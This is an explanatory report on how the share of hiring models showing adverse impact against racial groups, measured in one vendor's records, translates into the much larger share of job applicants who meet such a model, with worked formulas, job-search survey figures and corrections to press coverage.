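# How the share of biased hiring models translates into the share of job applicants who meet one

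## How screening tools are sold and what counts as bias against a group

Algorithmic hiring is the use of software to score, rank or filter job applicants. Many employers buy this software from vendors, and a person who applies for several jobs may be screened by several vendors' tools without learning which ones. Some tools recommend members of one racial group markedly less often than members of another. Testing each tool shows what share of them have this bias, but an applicant's chance of meeting a biased tool also depends on how many applications each tool handles and how many jobs the applicant applies for. If one tool in twenty is biased against a group, the share of that group's applicants who meet it could be well under one in twenty or well over half.

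Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained and analysed the best data on this, which come from a single vendor, pymetrics (*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026). No known data follow applicants across vendors, so any figure for several vendors together is calculated rather than observed.

### From application to recommendation

*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) divides hiring into roughly four stages: sourcing (building a pool of candidates), screening, interviewing and selection. The tools discussed here are used at the screening stage. Some vendors score questionnaires, some analyse recorded video interviews, and some, including pymetrics, score games.

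When a graduate applies for an analyst job at a bank that uses pymetrics, the bank directs them to the vendor's platform to play 12 or 16 short games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and appetite for risk. Software turns their play into numerical features, which a model built for that job turns into a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 becomes "recommend" and a score below it "do not recommend", though some clients prefer three colour bands or five tiers. The bank's recruiters see the result when they decide whom to interview. Pymetrics keeps the features for 330 days, and if the graduate applies to another of its clients in that time, the next model uses the same features.

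An applicant labelled "do not recommend" is usually rejected. The average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications, far more than a recruiting team can read, and about 42% of applications got the negative label. Bommasani and colleagues could not see what employers did with the recommendations, so they made the reasonable assumption that a negative label meant rejection. They also cite earlier work in which recruiters with fewer applications to handle shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18 to 31% of the time, so the assumption is safest for large employers whose vacancies attract many applicants. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting that AI filtering accounts for the vast majority of rejections. A positive label only puts the applicant in the pool that a human considers.

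### Vendor, model and position

A vendor is a company, a model is one trained scoring rule, and a position is one job opening or role at one employer. People often say "the tool" without specifying which of the three they mean, and the distinction matters a good deal when counting.

Pymetrics trained its models separately for each client. It used the game features of at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative examples. Two banks hiring analysts would normally get different models because each supplied different staff. However, the records cover 555 models for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, or about three positions per model, and 42 of the models screened applicants at more than one company. An applicant screened by the same model at two companies gets the same score at both.

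In April 2019, Raghavan and colleagues reviewed the websites of 18 assessment vendors and sorted their products by how much they were tailored to the employer. Eight vendors offered custom models that use the employer's own data, eight offered semi-custom models tailored without that data, and three offered pre-built models. Some vendors sold more than one kind, and three disclosed too little to classify. Vendors normally sell the same pre-built model to many employers.

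### How many employers, and how few vendors

Estimates of how many employers use such tools differ by a factor of nearly two. O'Bannon (2026) puts the share at 87% in *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*. Two months later, Hale (2026) reported in *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment* that most firms were not yet using it. Mallett (2025), in *Study*, described research by Ipsos and Google in which about half of HR executives used AI to hire. Much of the spread probably comes from differing definitions, since "using AI to hire" can mean drafting a job advert or rejecting a candidate. The World Economic Forum's *Hiring with AI doesn't have to be so inhumane* (2025) more specifically reports that 88% of companies use some form of AI for initial screening, but the article is largely about one company's AI interviewer and its benefits.

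The most widely repeated figure is that 90% of employers use these tools. It comes from *Hidden Workers*, a 2021 report by Fuller, Raman and colleagues from Harvard Business School and the consulting firm Accenture. They surveyed 2,275 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany in January and February 2020, all at firms with at least 50 staff. They reported that more than 90% of employers used their "recruitment management system" to filter or rank candidates at the first step (94% for middle-skills jobs and 92% for high-skills ones).

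The same survey found that only 63% of employers had a recruitment management system at all. Employers without one cannot filter with it, so the 90% almost certainly describes those that had one. On that reading the share of all surveyed employers who filtered or ranked this way was about 58 or 59%. For the United States, where 75% had such a system, it would be about 70%, provided American users filtered at the same rate as the rest. (These are calculations from the published percentages; Fuller and colleagues do not give them.)

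The figure also includes simple rules, such as requiring a degree, that most readers would not now think of as AI. Close to half of the employers screened out résumés with an employment gap of more than six months, and recruiters never saw those applications.

Later citations omit both qualifications. Bommasani and colleagues cite the report as showing that over 90% of US employers rely on hiring algorithms, although two-thirds of the respondents were in Europe. The same researchers' summary for a general audience, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), calls the algorithms "AI screening tools". The World Economic Forum article says that more than 90% of employers use an automated system, without specifying a country, and Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* links to that article for its own 90% figure. Verdict, a business news site,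 dates the study to 2019 and says that 90% of employers use an applicant tracking system, which is a different kind of software. It is safer to say that a majority of mid-sized and large employers in three countries used software to filter or rank applicants in early 2020, often by simple rules.

These surveys all count employers, but applicants are not spread evenly across employers. In the Harvard survey, 69% of firms with more than 1,000 workers had a recruitment management system, compared with 63% of firms overall. Large firms presumably also receive more applications each, so the share of applications that pass through such software is probably higher than the share of employers that have it.

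Evidence on vendor concentration is thinner. According to a trade article that Bommasani and colleagues cite, more than 60 of the Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten biggest US federal agencies used HireVue, which sells video, game and question-based assessments, in May 2023. Stanford HAI says more broadly that most employers rely on the same few vendors. Neither source gives market shares, and a client list does not show how many of a client's positions go through the tool. Of the 18 vendors of 2019, 14 had 50 employees or fewer. A count of vendors can also overstate how many separate systems applicants meet, because different vendors can build on the same model. Talenteria, one of the two recruitment platforms that Privacy International tested, uses OpenAI's ChatGPT for initial screening.

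### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

A standard US test of whether a screening step disadvantages a group starts with the selection rate, the share of the group's applicants who pass the step. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the selection rate of the group with the highest rate. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies have applied since 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

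Suppose 100 White and 100 Black applicants go through a model for one position, and it recommends 58 of the first group and 43 of the second. The impact ratio is 0.43 / 0.58 = 0.74, which is under 0.8. Chance alone can produce a low ratio, however, so Bommasani and colleagues also require statistical significance, using a two-sample test:

$$z = \frac{s_{top} - s_g}{\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})\left(\frac{1}{n_{top}} + \frac{1}{n_g}\right)}}$$

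Here $s_{top}$ and $s_g$ are the two groups' selection rates, $n_{top}$ and $n_g$ are their numbers of applicants, and $\bar{s}$ is the selection rate for both groups combined. A position shows adverse impact if the ratio is under 0.8 and $z$ is at least 1.96, the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. In the example, the ratio is under 0.8, $\bar{s}$ is 0.505 and $z$ is 2.12, so the position shows adverse impact.

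The second condition depends heavily on the number of applicants. With the same two rates but fewer than about 86 people in each group, $z$ would be too small to meet it. The same would be true if 1,000 White applicants and only 30 Black applicants had applied and the model had recommended 580 and 13 of them. The ratio would be 0.75, almost as bad as before, but $z$ would be about 1.6. A position may therefore pass because too few people from a group applied for the test to confirm a real disparity.

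The guidelines assess selection separately for each job. Bommasani and colleagues explain why with the analogy of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still show equal overall rates for men and women. Pooling a vendor's positions can hide such disparities. One model may also serve several positions with different applicants, so it can show adverse impact at one position and none at another. Below, "biased model" is shorthand for a model, or its use at a position, that shows adverse impact against the group in question.

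A model can be biased in this sense and still be lawful. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, adverse impact can be enough to open an investigation, and it counts as evidence in court. As Raghavan and colleagues explain, the employer can then answer that its procedure is valid (it measures something that matters for the job) and that the business needs it. An employer who shows this can still lose if the other side identifies an alternative that would have had less adverse impact at little extra cost. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent evidence on how well the pymetrics models predicted good work, or on whether less discriminatory ones were available, so their data cannot show how any such case would end.

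The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026 and the effective date for January 2027. No final rule had been issued at the time of that report. According to the EEOC's abstract, other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines. Rescission would change how much legal weight a ratio of 0.74 carries in the United States, but would not affect the ratio as a measurement.

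### Three shares

Once each model is labeled biased or not, three different shares can be calculated. The share of biased models, $p$, is the number of biased models divided by the number tested, each counted once. The application share, $q$, is the share of a group's applications that go to models biased against it. Reach is the share of the group's applicants who apply to at least one such model.

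The share of hiring models that are biased can differ from the share of applicants who meet one. In a hypothetical market, five models, A to E, screen ten applicants from one group. Each applicant applies to two positions, which makes 20 applications. Only model A is biased against the group.

| Model | Biased against the group? | Applications | From applicants number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 6 | 1 (twice), 2, 3, 4, 5 |
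| B | No | 5 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 8 |
| C | No | 4 | 4, 6, 7, 9 |
| D | No | 3 | 5, 8, 10 |
| E | No | 2 | 9, 10 |

One model in five, model A, is biased, so $p$, the share an auditor would report after testing the models, is 20%. Six of the 20 applications go to model A, so $q$ is 30%. Those six come from five of the ten applicants, because applicant 1 applied to two positions that use model A. Reach, the share of applicants who have met the biased model, is therefore 50%.

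The application share exceeds the share of models here because model A receives more than the four applications an even split would give it. Reach is higher still because everyone applies twice. Applicant 1 slightly narrows the gap between reach and application share, since meeting model A a second time adds an application but no new person.

Not every applicant who meets a biased model loses a job because of it. At the rates in the earlier example, the biased model would still recommend 43% of the group's applicants, and many of the others would not have been recommended even at the top group's rate. The harm therefore has to be calculated separately from the share of applicants who meet a biased model.

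The gap can also close or reverse. Suppose model E were the biased one instead of model A. The share of biased models would still be 20%, but only two of the 20 applications would go to a biased model, an application share of 10%. Reach would be 20%. An audit that counted each model once would find 20% in both markets.

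## The arithmetic from biased models to exposed applicants

In the five-model market above, half of the group's applicants met the one biased model, partly because everyone applied twice. People looking for work usually apply far more than twice, so repeat applications can raise this share much more than they did in that example.

### Equal volumes, equal numbers of applications

Suppose a share $p$ of models is biased against a group, each model receives the same number of the group's applications, and every applicant sends $k$ applications, each to a model picked independently at random. One application goes to an unbiased model with probability $1-p$. All $k$ of them do so with probability $(1-p)^k$. Everyone else has met at least one biased model, so:

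$$\text{reach} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Share of biased models ($p$) | 1 application | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |

If one model in twenty is biased, about two-thirds of applicants who apply to 20 positions will meet a biased one. More than half of applicants will have met one by their 14th application if 5% of models are biased, by their seventh if 10% are, and by their fourth if 20% are.

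When $k \times p$ is small, reach is close to $k \times p$, the average number of biased models that an applicant meets. As $k$ grows, reach falls below this average because applicants who meet several biased models count only once toward reach. At $p$ = 10% and ten applications, the average is one, but 35% of applicants meet none, 39% meet one and 26% meet two or more. Each further application adds less to reach because more applicants have already met a biased model. At this $p$, the first application adds 10 percentage points, the tenth adds 3.9 and the twentieth adds 1.4.

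### Weighting models by the applications they receive

Models do not receive equal numbers of applications, and an applicant is more likely to meet a busy model than a quiet one. The formula still works if the application share $q$ replaces $p$. The two shares are linked by a simple ratio:

$$q = p \times \frac{\text{average applications per biased model}}{\text{average applications per model}}$$

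Both averages count only the group's own applications. If the average biased model screens three times as many of these applications as the average model overall, $q$ is three times $p$.

Take ten models that together receive 1,000 applications from a group. One belongs to a famous employer and receives 550, and the other nine receive 50 each. Exactly one model is biased.

| Biased model | $p$ | $q$ | Reach after five applications |
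|---|---|---|---|
| The famous employer's | 10% | 55% | 98% |
| One of the other nine | 10% | 5% | 23% |

Using $p$ instead of $q$ in the formula would give a reach of 41% in both markets, which is far too low in one and nearly double the correct figure in the other.

Real application volumes are this uneven or close to it. Metaview, a recruiting software company, found that jobs opened in 2026 had received 180.6 applications on average, while the median job had received 45, so a minority of very popular jobs must account for the difference. The recruiting platform Greenhouse gets around 254 applicants per job, according to Fortune (2026), and a few well-known companies receive a disproportionate share of them.

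$q$ is above $p$ if the biased models screen more applicants than the average model, and below $p$ if they screen fewer. The significance test is one reason to expect $q$ to be higher, because models with many applicants are more likely to be labelled biased. At pymetrics, $q$ was well above $p$ for both Black and Asian applicants. But large employers have more to lose from a lawsuit and may check their tools more carefully, which would lower $q$.

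### When some people apply far more than others

So far everyone has sent the same number of applications. Let $K$ be the number sent by an applicant picked at random. Reach is then an average over applicants:

$$\text{reach} = 1-E\left[(1-q)^K\right]$$

Here $E$ means the average across everyone in the group who applied at all. Putting the average number of applications into the simpler formula instead gives too high an answer whenever some people apply more often than others.

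Compare two markets in which $q$ is 10% and applicants send five applications on average. In one, everyone sends five, and reach is 41%. In the other, eight applicants in ten send one and the remaining two send 21 each. The eight have a 10% chance of meeting a biased model and the two have an 89% chance, so reach is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 89%, or about 26%. The same number of applications went to biased models in both markets. In the second, most of them came from people who would have met a biased model anyway, since a person's 21st application adds only 1.2 points to the chance of having met one. (The general result is Jensen's inequality: $(1-q)^K$ is a convex function of $K$, so spreading $K$ out raises its average and lowers reach.)

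The size of this effect depends on why the numbers of applications differ. *The Matching Function* (2026), a theoretical work on how applicants and vacancies pair up, gives each applicant a search intensity, the probability of applying to any given vacancy. The number of applications then follows a binomial distribution, so even people with the same intensity will send somewhat different numbers by chance. If everyone had the same intensity and averaged five applications across a large market, reach at $q$ = 10% would be about 39%, only two points below the equal-numbers figure. The drop to 26% therefore requires real differences in search intensity.

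The pymetrics records give a full distribution of $K$, but only for applications to that vendor's clients. Bommasani and colleagues report that 84% of applicants applied once, 11% twice and 3% three times, and that only 522 of nearly 3.4 million applied exactly ten times. The average was 1.24 applications. If $q$ were 10%, this distribution would give a reach of 12.1%, compared with 12.3% if everyone had sent the average number of applications. The difference is small because few people applied many times. Most of these people presumably also applied to employers that do not use pymetrics, and the records omit those applications.

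### When the formula gives too high or too low an answer

The calculation depends on several assumptions, and some of them are more dangerous than others.

The riskiest assumption is that an applicant's draws are independent. If everyone in a group sends $k$ applications, reach must be between $q$ and $k \times q$, however the applications are arranged. With $q$ at 10% and five applications each, the range is 10% to 50%. Reach is 10% when each person's five applications all go to biased models or all go to unbiased ones. It is 50% when nobody meets two biased models. Independence gives 41%, close to the top of the range, so a failure of this assumption can lower reach much more than it can raise it.

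Reach can also be lower than calculated. Accountants mostly apply for accounting jobs, so if biased models are concentrated in a few occupations, some people will meet them repeatedly and others never. The same happens when employers share a model, because anyone who applies to several of them meets the same model each time. Reach is higher than calculated, though by a smaller margin, when people avoid applying to the same place twice. If there were only ten models, one of them biased, and everyone picked five different ones, reach would be 50%.

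The formula also requires that nothing steers the group toward or away from biased tools. A calculation from $p$, or from the volumes of all applicants combined, would underestimate reach if recruiters or targeted job adverts sent more of the group's members to employers with biased models, and overestimate it if members had learned to avoid those employers. Measuring $q$ on the group's own applications solves this for the group as a whole but not for differences within it. If half the group faces a $q$ of 20% and the other half a $q$ of zero, the average is 10%, but reach after five applications is 34% instead of the 41% that a uniform 10% would give.

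The calculation also assumes that bias stays fixed over time. An audit in January is weak evidence about applications in December if the vendor has retrained its models in between. The old figure overstates reach for later applications if the vendor has removed bias since the audit, and understates it if new bias has appeared. Pooling several years of data can also make reach too high, because a model that was biased for six months may count as biased for the whole period.

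Finally, the formula assumes that the number of applications a person sends does not depend on what happened to the earlier ones, but in practice it does. The *Job Application Behavior Report*, a survey by the job site Monster, found that 51% of job seekers apply more often because employers do not reply. Rejection by a biased model is one cause of silence, so some of the extra applications come from people who have already met one. Suppose everyone applies once and only those who met a biased model apply a second time. At $q$ = 10%, true reach is 10%, since nobody new meets a biased model in the second round, but the formula gives 10.9%. The error is small in this example and would grow with longer searches.

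### How many applications job seekers send

The best US survey of how many jobs people apply for is now eight years old. *How do jobseekers search for jobs?* (Dalton and Groen, 2020) uses questions that the Bureau of Labor Statistics added to its monthly household survey in May and September 2018. Unemployed people who had looked for work in the past four weeks reported applying for an average of 13.67 jobs in the past two months. The average was lowest, at 10.32, for people unemployed for less than five weeks, and highest, at 17.22, for those unemployed for 15 to 26 weeks.

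These averages are approximate, even though they are given to two decimal places. Respondents chose from bands (1 to 10, 11 to 20, 21 to 80, and 81 or more), and Dalton and Groen assigned everyone the middle of their band, except in the top band, where they assigned 81. Someone who sent 200 applications is counted as having sent 81. The sample also excludes people who were looking for a new job while employed.

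Surveys and platform data since then mostly show increases, but the levels differ widely. NACE, the US association of college careers offices, surveyed 1,479 graduating seniors. Its *Class of 2025 College Grads Responded to Challenges* (2025) reports an average of 10 applications, up from six for the class of 2024. Inside Higher Ed's report on the student job platform Handshake gives a figure of about 16.5 applications for the same class, 21% more than the year before.

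Platforms for job seekers in general disagree much more:

- Users of Simplify, an employment platform, sent an average of 45 applications in May 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Burleigh (2026), in *LinkedIn CEO says that job seekers are sending out 30% more applications*, gives the 2024 average as 22 a month.
- Huntr's *The Q1 2026 Job Search Trends Report* (2026) covers 139,927 applications by 25,635 active job seekers who use its tracking tool. That works out at about 5.5 each over three months.

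Per month, the Simplify figure is about 25 times the Huntr figure. Neither is likely to represent job seekers in general. Huntr counts only the applications its users record, and people who sign up for an application platform may well be planning to send many. The Simplify data include 150 million applications by one million users over a year, or 12.5 per user per month, so the figure of 45 probably describes only users who were active in that month. According to an earlier Huntr report, the most active 10% of job seekers send 83 applications a week. If a tenth of users had kept that up for a whole quarter, they alone would have raised the average above 100, so the figure of 83 probably describes busy weeks.

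Official records of job applications can be unreliable too. *Duration Dependence and Job Search over the Spell* (2025) uses the activity reports that job seekers file with a public employment service, which in February 2020 began recommending 6 to 20 applications a month as standard. It also cites research showing that many job seekers in Denmark, who had to apply for 1.5 to 2 jobs a week, recorded just enough applications to meet the requirement and left out the rest. Counts from such a system would understate $K$, most of all for the people who apply most.

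Many of the most striking figures count applications per job, which is different from $K$. ISE (2026), the UK's Institute of Student Employers, reports a record 141 applications per graduate role. Stanford HAI reports that companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level positions as in 2022. Central Washington University's *What 2025 taught us about the labor market* (2026) gives 23 applications per full-time job for the class of 2026, up from 11 for the class of 2023. Applications per job can rise because each person applies more, which raises $K$, but they can also rise without raising $K$ if more people are looking or there are fewer jobs.

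Burleigh reports that LinkedIn's chief executive, Dan Shapero, says job seekers send 30% more applications than before the pandemic. If that is a rise per person, and if it applied to the unemployed people in the 2018 survey, they would now average about 18 applications over two months. This guess combines two different populations, but it is more cautious than doubling or tripling the 2018 figure to match the growth in applications per job.

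The rise in applications also began before the recent AI tools. In *Job Applications and Labor Market Flows*, Birinci, See and Wee (2022) noted that applications had risen over time while the job-finding rate had not changed. In their economic model, employers respond to more applications by investing more in identifying good matches. If that is right, growth in applications raises reach both because people apply to more positions and because employers screen more heavily, while applicants are hardly more likely to find work.

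### Plausible reach

The table below applies the simple formula to these averages. All of the percentages are calculated, assuming that everyone sends the average number of applications and that a model screens every one.

| Who and when | Average applications | Reach at $q$ = 5% | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huntr users, January to March 2026 | 5.5 | 24% | 44% | 70% |
| Class of 2025, NACE survey | 10 | 40% | 65% | 89% |
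| Unemployed people, two months in 2018 (Dalton and Groen) | 13.7 | 50% | 76% | 95% |
| Class of 2025, Handshake | 16.5 | 57% | 82% | 97% |
| Simplify users, May 2025 | 45 | 90% | 99% | over 99% |

Both assumptions make the figures too high. Not every employer uses a screening model, and an application read only by a human cannot go to a biased one. If models screen half of a group's applications, and 10% of those go to biased models, each application has a 5% chance of going to a biased model, so the 5% column applies. For people unemployed in 2018, that lowers the share who encounter a biased model from 76% to 50%.

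Reach falls further when applicants send unequal numbers of applications. Dalton and Groen did not publish how many people fell into each band, but the average limits how unequal the numbers can have been. The most unequal distribution that fits an average of 13.67 puts about 89% of applicants in the lowest band, at 5.5 applications each, and 11% in the highest, at 81. With a 5% chance per application, reach would then be 33%. The true distribution lies between that extreme and perfect equality, so on these assumptions between a third and a half of the group's applicants would have met a biased model during a two-month search.

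People with long searches are much more likely to meet a biased model. Of the Huntr users who received a first offer between April 2025 and March 2026 after logging at least 11 applications, 31% had sent 11 to 20, while 20% had sent 51 to 100 and 14% more than 100. If each user sent the middle number of applications in their band, or 101 in the top band, a 5% chance of meeting a biased model per application would mean that about 79% of them met at least one. The share would be 91% if they had all sent the average of 46. *What It (Actually) Takes to Land a Job* (Amelia C., 2026) reports a survey of students that found an average of 78 applications to get hired. If everyone sent that many, even a 2% chance per application would mean that about 79% met a biased model.

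All of these calculations treat each application as an encounter with a different model, but the numbers of applications, distinct models and distinct vendors can all differ. The correct value of $k$ is the number of different models an applicant meets, provided the models are independent of one another. For example, someone might send 14 applications and meet only seven models, each of them twice. If 10% of models are biased and all models handle equal volumes, that person has a 52% chance of meeting a biased one. Setting $k$ to 14 would give 77%.

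Within pymetrics, the number of models an applicant met was close to the number of applications they made. A random sample of applicants had met 1.23 models each on average, compared with 1.24 applications per person in the full data. The gap could be larger over a whole job search, because some people apply to the same company repeatedly and may get the same model each time. A later Huntr report, for the second quarter of 2026, suggests that heavy repetition is uncommon. People who had applied once to a company accounted for 82,625 applications, while those who had applied eight or more times accounted for 2,266.

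The number of vendors is lower still. No public data show how many screening vendors a typical applicant meets, but data on applicant tracking systems, the software that receives and stores applications, roughly indicate how quickly vendors repeat. Three such systems (Greenhouse, Workday and Ashby) handled 61% of the applications that Huntr users sent through tracking systems in early 2026. At Huntr's reported market shares, 14 applications sent at random would pass through five to eight different systems on average. Most of these systems do little automatic scoring, so they are only a stand-in for screening vendors. The number of vendors affects reach only if models from the same vendor tend to be biased against the same groups.

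## What 4 million applications to one vendor's models show

So far the application share, $q$, has been an assumed number. The pymetrics records give measured values for several groups. They also list how many of the vendor's positions each person applied to, so they can be used to check the reach formula.

### What the records contain

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, covering December 2018 to December 2022. Each applicant had one ID across all the employers, so the researchers could see when the same person applied to several of them. Just over half the employers had annual revenue above $5 billion. Most of the positions were white-collar, but 13% of applications were for manual work moving goods and materials.

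About 55% of the employers were in North America, a quarter in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and most of the rest in Asia and the Pacific. Fewer than half of the applicants gave a country, and about a third of those who did gave the United States. US discrimination law presumably does not cover many of these jobs, so the four-fifths rule is partly a general benchmark here.

About 40% of applicants stated their race. Of all applicants, 16.8% said they were Asian, 14.2% White, 3.6% Black and 3.0% Hispanic or Latino, and the rest of those who stated their race chose another category. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, so some employers' applicants were never asked. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing answers. They tested a position only if at least 30 of its applicants had stated their race, which left 772 positions to test for bias against Black applicants and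 883 for bias against Asian applicants.

The vendor, pymetrics, supplied the data voluntarily. Under the agreement, it could review a draft for 30 days and demand the removal of confidential company information, but it could not veto publication.

### The three shares by group

The table gives the measured shares, with $p$ counted by position.

| Group | Biased positions | Share of tested positions ($p$) | Share of the group's applications ($q$) | Share of the group's applicants (reach) |
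|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 82 | 10.62% | 25.87% | 30.70% |
| Asian | 47 | 5.32% | 14.74% | 18.53% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 6 | 0.80% | 1.56% | 2.03% |
| White | 4 | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1.09% |
| Black women | 56 | 8.48% | 43.84% | 50.78% |
| Black men | 71 | 9.67% | 35.43% | 40.65% |
| Women | 17 | 1.75% | 0.56% | 0.72% |
| Men | 1 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.02% |

About one tested position in ten was biased against Black applicants, and nearly a third of Black applicants applied to at least one of these positions. Both shares were lower for Asian applicants, but many more Asian people applied, so 105,118 of them applied to at least one position biased against them, compared with 36,921 Black applicants.

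The first two columns count positions, although Bommasani and colleagues label them "biased models". They tested 772 positions for bias against Black applicants, more than the 555 models in the data, so some positions share a model. The share of distinct models that were biased could therefore be higher or lower than 10.62%, and the researchers did not publish it. The counts also depend on the significance threshold. Without a correction for running many tests at once, 136 positions would count as biased against Black applicants instead of 82.

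The application shares for Black women and Black men are both far above the 25.87% for all Black applicants, even though the two groups together contain nearly the same people. This is probably because the benchmark at each position is the highest selection rate of any group, and that rate depends on whether the groups are races or combinations of race and gender, such as White women. The highest rate among the combined groups is normally at least as high as the highest rate among races, because a race's overall rate is an average of the rates for its women and men. A higher benchmark pushes more impact ratios below 0.8.

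Black women and Black men together sent 59,930 applications to positions biased against their own combination of race and gender. That is about 39% of their applications, calculated from the published percentages, compared with 26% when the test uses race alone. Because $q$ depends on how the groups are defined, any quoted value should come with that definition.

Comparing all women with men can hide bias against Black women, because a position that disadvantages Black women but favours White women may show no bias against women overall. Fewer than 1% of women applied to a position biased against women, but half of Black women applied to at least one biased against Black women.

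### Why application volume raises exposure for some groups and lowers it for women

$p$ and $q$ differ because some models receive more applications than others. The averages below are approximate because they are calculated from the published counts and percentages. The last column is $q$ divided by $p$.

| Group | The group's applications per biased position | Per tested position | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
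| Black | 488 | 200 | 2.4 |
| Asian | 2,454 | 886 | 2.8 |
| Black women | 532 | 103 | 5.2 |
| Women | 284 | 887 | 0.3 |

The average position biased against Black applicants drew 2.4 times as many Black applicants as the average tested position, so 10.62% of positions received 25.87% of Black applicants' applications. For Black women, the ratio was above five. The 17 positions biased against women as a whole drew far fewer applications than average, so their share of applications was only about a third of their share of positions.

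Some of the excess for Black and Asian applicants may come from the significance test, which detects disparities more easily at busy positions. If the test missed real disparities at small positions, the true $p$ would be higher than 10.62% and the ratio lower than 2.4. This cannot explain the result for women, because a busy position with an impact ratio under 0.8 against women would almost certainly have reached significance. The lack of such positions is good evidence that the busiest ones recommended women at close to the same rate as men, or at a higher one.

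A few very large positions account for most of the exposure of Black applicants. Counting by application, Bommasani and colleagues report that 23.3% of positions account for 80% of the adverse impact. They presumably mean 23.3% of the biased positions, or about 19 of the 82. If so, those 19 received about 32,000 applications from Black applicants, or about 1,700 each, and the other 63 received about 127 each, fewer than the average tested position.

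If the vendor had removed the bias at those 19 positions alone, $p$ would have fallen only from 10.6% to about 8.2%, but $q$ would have fallen from 26% to about 5%. An auditor who wanted to reduce exposure quickly would start with those positions. The same concentration makes $q$ less stable than $p$, because one large client joining or leaving could change $q$ by a percentage point or more while barely changing $p$.

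Bias against Black applicants was also more common in some kinds of work than others. It affected 8 of 48 computing and mathematical positions, 16 of 115 in business and finance, and 5 of 34 in management, but only 2 of 64 in sales. These figures should be read cautiously, because 425 of the 772 positions had no occupational code. But if the pattern is real, Black applicants who apply only for computing jobs are more likely to meet a model biased against them than the overall figure suggests, and those who apply only for sales jobs are less likely to.

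### Two steps from 10.6% to 30.7%

For Black applicants, the figure rises from 10.62% of positions to 30.70% of people for two reasons. Some positions receive more applications than others, which raises the figure to 25.87%. This increase of 15.3 percentage points is about three-quarters of the total rise. The remaining 4.8 points arise because some people apply more than once.

The second step is small because few people applied to more than one of the vendor's positions. The 36,921 Black applicants who met a biased position sent a total of 39,986 applications to such positions, so more than nine in ten of these applicants met only one.

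Each group's predicted reach comes from combining the measured $q$ with the published distribution of applications per person, in which 84% of people applied once. These predictions are this report's own calculations and do not come from Bommasani and colleagues.

| Group | Reach predicted from $q$ | Reach measured |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 29.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Black women | 48.6% | 50.8% |
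| Women | 0.70% | 0.72% |

The predictions are all slightly low, partly because the published distribution covers everyone, while these groups applied more often than average. Black applicants sent about 1.29 applications each and Asian applicants about 1.38, compared with 1.24 for all applicants. Using $p$ instead of $q$ in the formula would give a reach of only 12.8% for Black applicants, less than half the measured figure.

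This agreement is only a weak test of the formula. The formula's riskiest assumption is that a person's applications are independent draws, which makes no difference for someone who applied once. Given how many applications Black applicants sent, reach could not have exceeded about 33% even if no one had met a biased position twice, and heavy clustering would have lowered it to roughly 26%. Any plausible pattern would therefore have been within a few points of the prediction. The result supports the arithmetic, but it is little evidence of how well the formula would work for someone who sends 20 applications.

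Repetition could add more than volume in a longer search. If every Black applicant had sent exactly two applications to this vendor's positions, with $q$ unchanged and independent draws, reach would have been 45%, and repetition would have added 19 points, more than volume did. With five applications each, reach would have been 78%. The three-to-one split comes from one vendor's records, in which most people appear once, so it can't be assumed to hold for a whole job search.

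### How news reports misquote the figures

Press coverage often gets these numbers wrong. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in Fortune's *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that 10.62% of the jobs in the dataset showed adverse impact on Black applicants. In *AI tools lead to ‘clear racial disparities’ in job hiring*, the Financial Times similarly refers to one in ten of the positions in the dataset. The correct figure is 82 of the 772 positions tested, whereas 10.62% of all 1,746 positions in the dataset would be 185. Applying the percentage to the whole dataset is an easy mistake, because Bommasani and colleagues give it just after explaining that they studied each of the 1,746 positions separately. Dividing 82 by 1,746 to get 4.7% would also be wrong, since no one knows how many of the 974 untested positions were biased.

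The other misquotation began in the researchers' own summary for Stanford HAI, which says that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions biased against them. Those percentages are shares of applications. The summary therefore understates how many people met a biased position, since the shares of applicants are 31% and 19%. The same error appears in Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026), in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (2026) and in HR Brew's *AI hiring tools may be more biased than we thought*. The researchers' project page gives the figures correctly.

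DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, also states the figure correctly and cautions that it does not mean a quarter of Black applicants suffered discrimination.

HR Dive also describes the 26% correctly but reports that a single algorithm screened applicants for all the positions, when there were 555 models. If there had been only one model, its effects could have varied from job to job, but there would have been no share of biased models to estimate.

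### Possible reasons for the disparities

Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Stanford University that no one knows why the models recommended some groups less often. The models scored only how applicants played the games, and applicants did not have to provide a name, a photograph or a list of schools.

In an interview with the researchers (Smith 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*), Sarah Bana guesses that the games may pick up behaviour that differs between racial groups for reasons unrelated to the job. One game measures tolerance for risk by having players pop balloons. Someone living near the poverty line may treat risk differently from someone who has never gone hungry, and poverty rates differ between racial groups. Bana also points out that the models learn from each client's current employees, who may not be very diverse.

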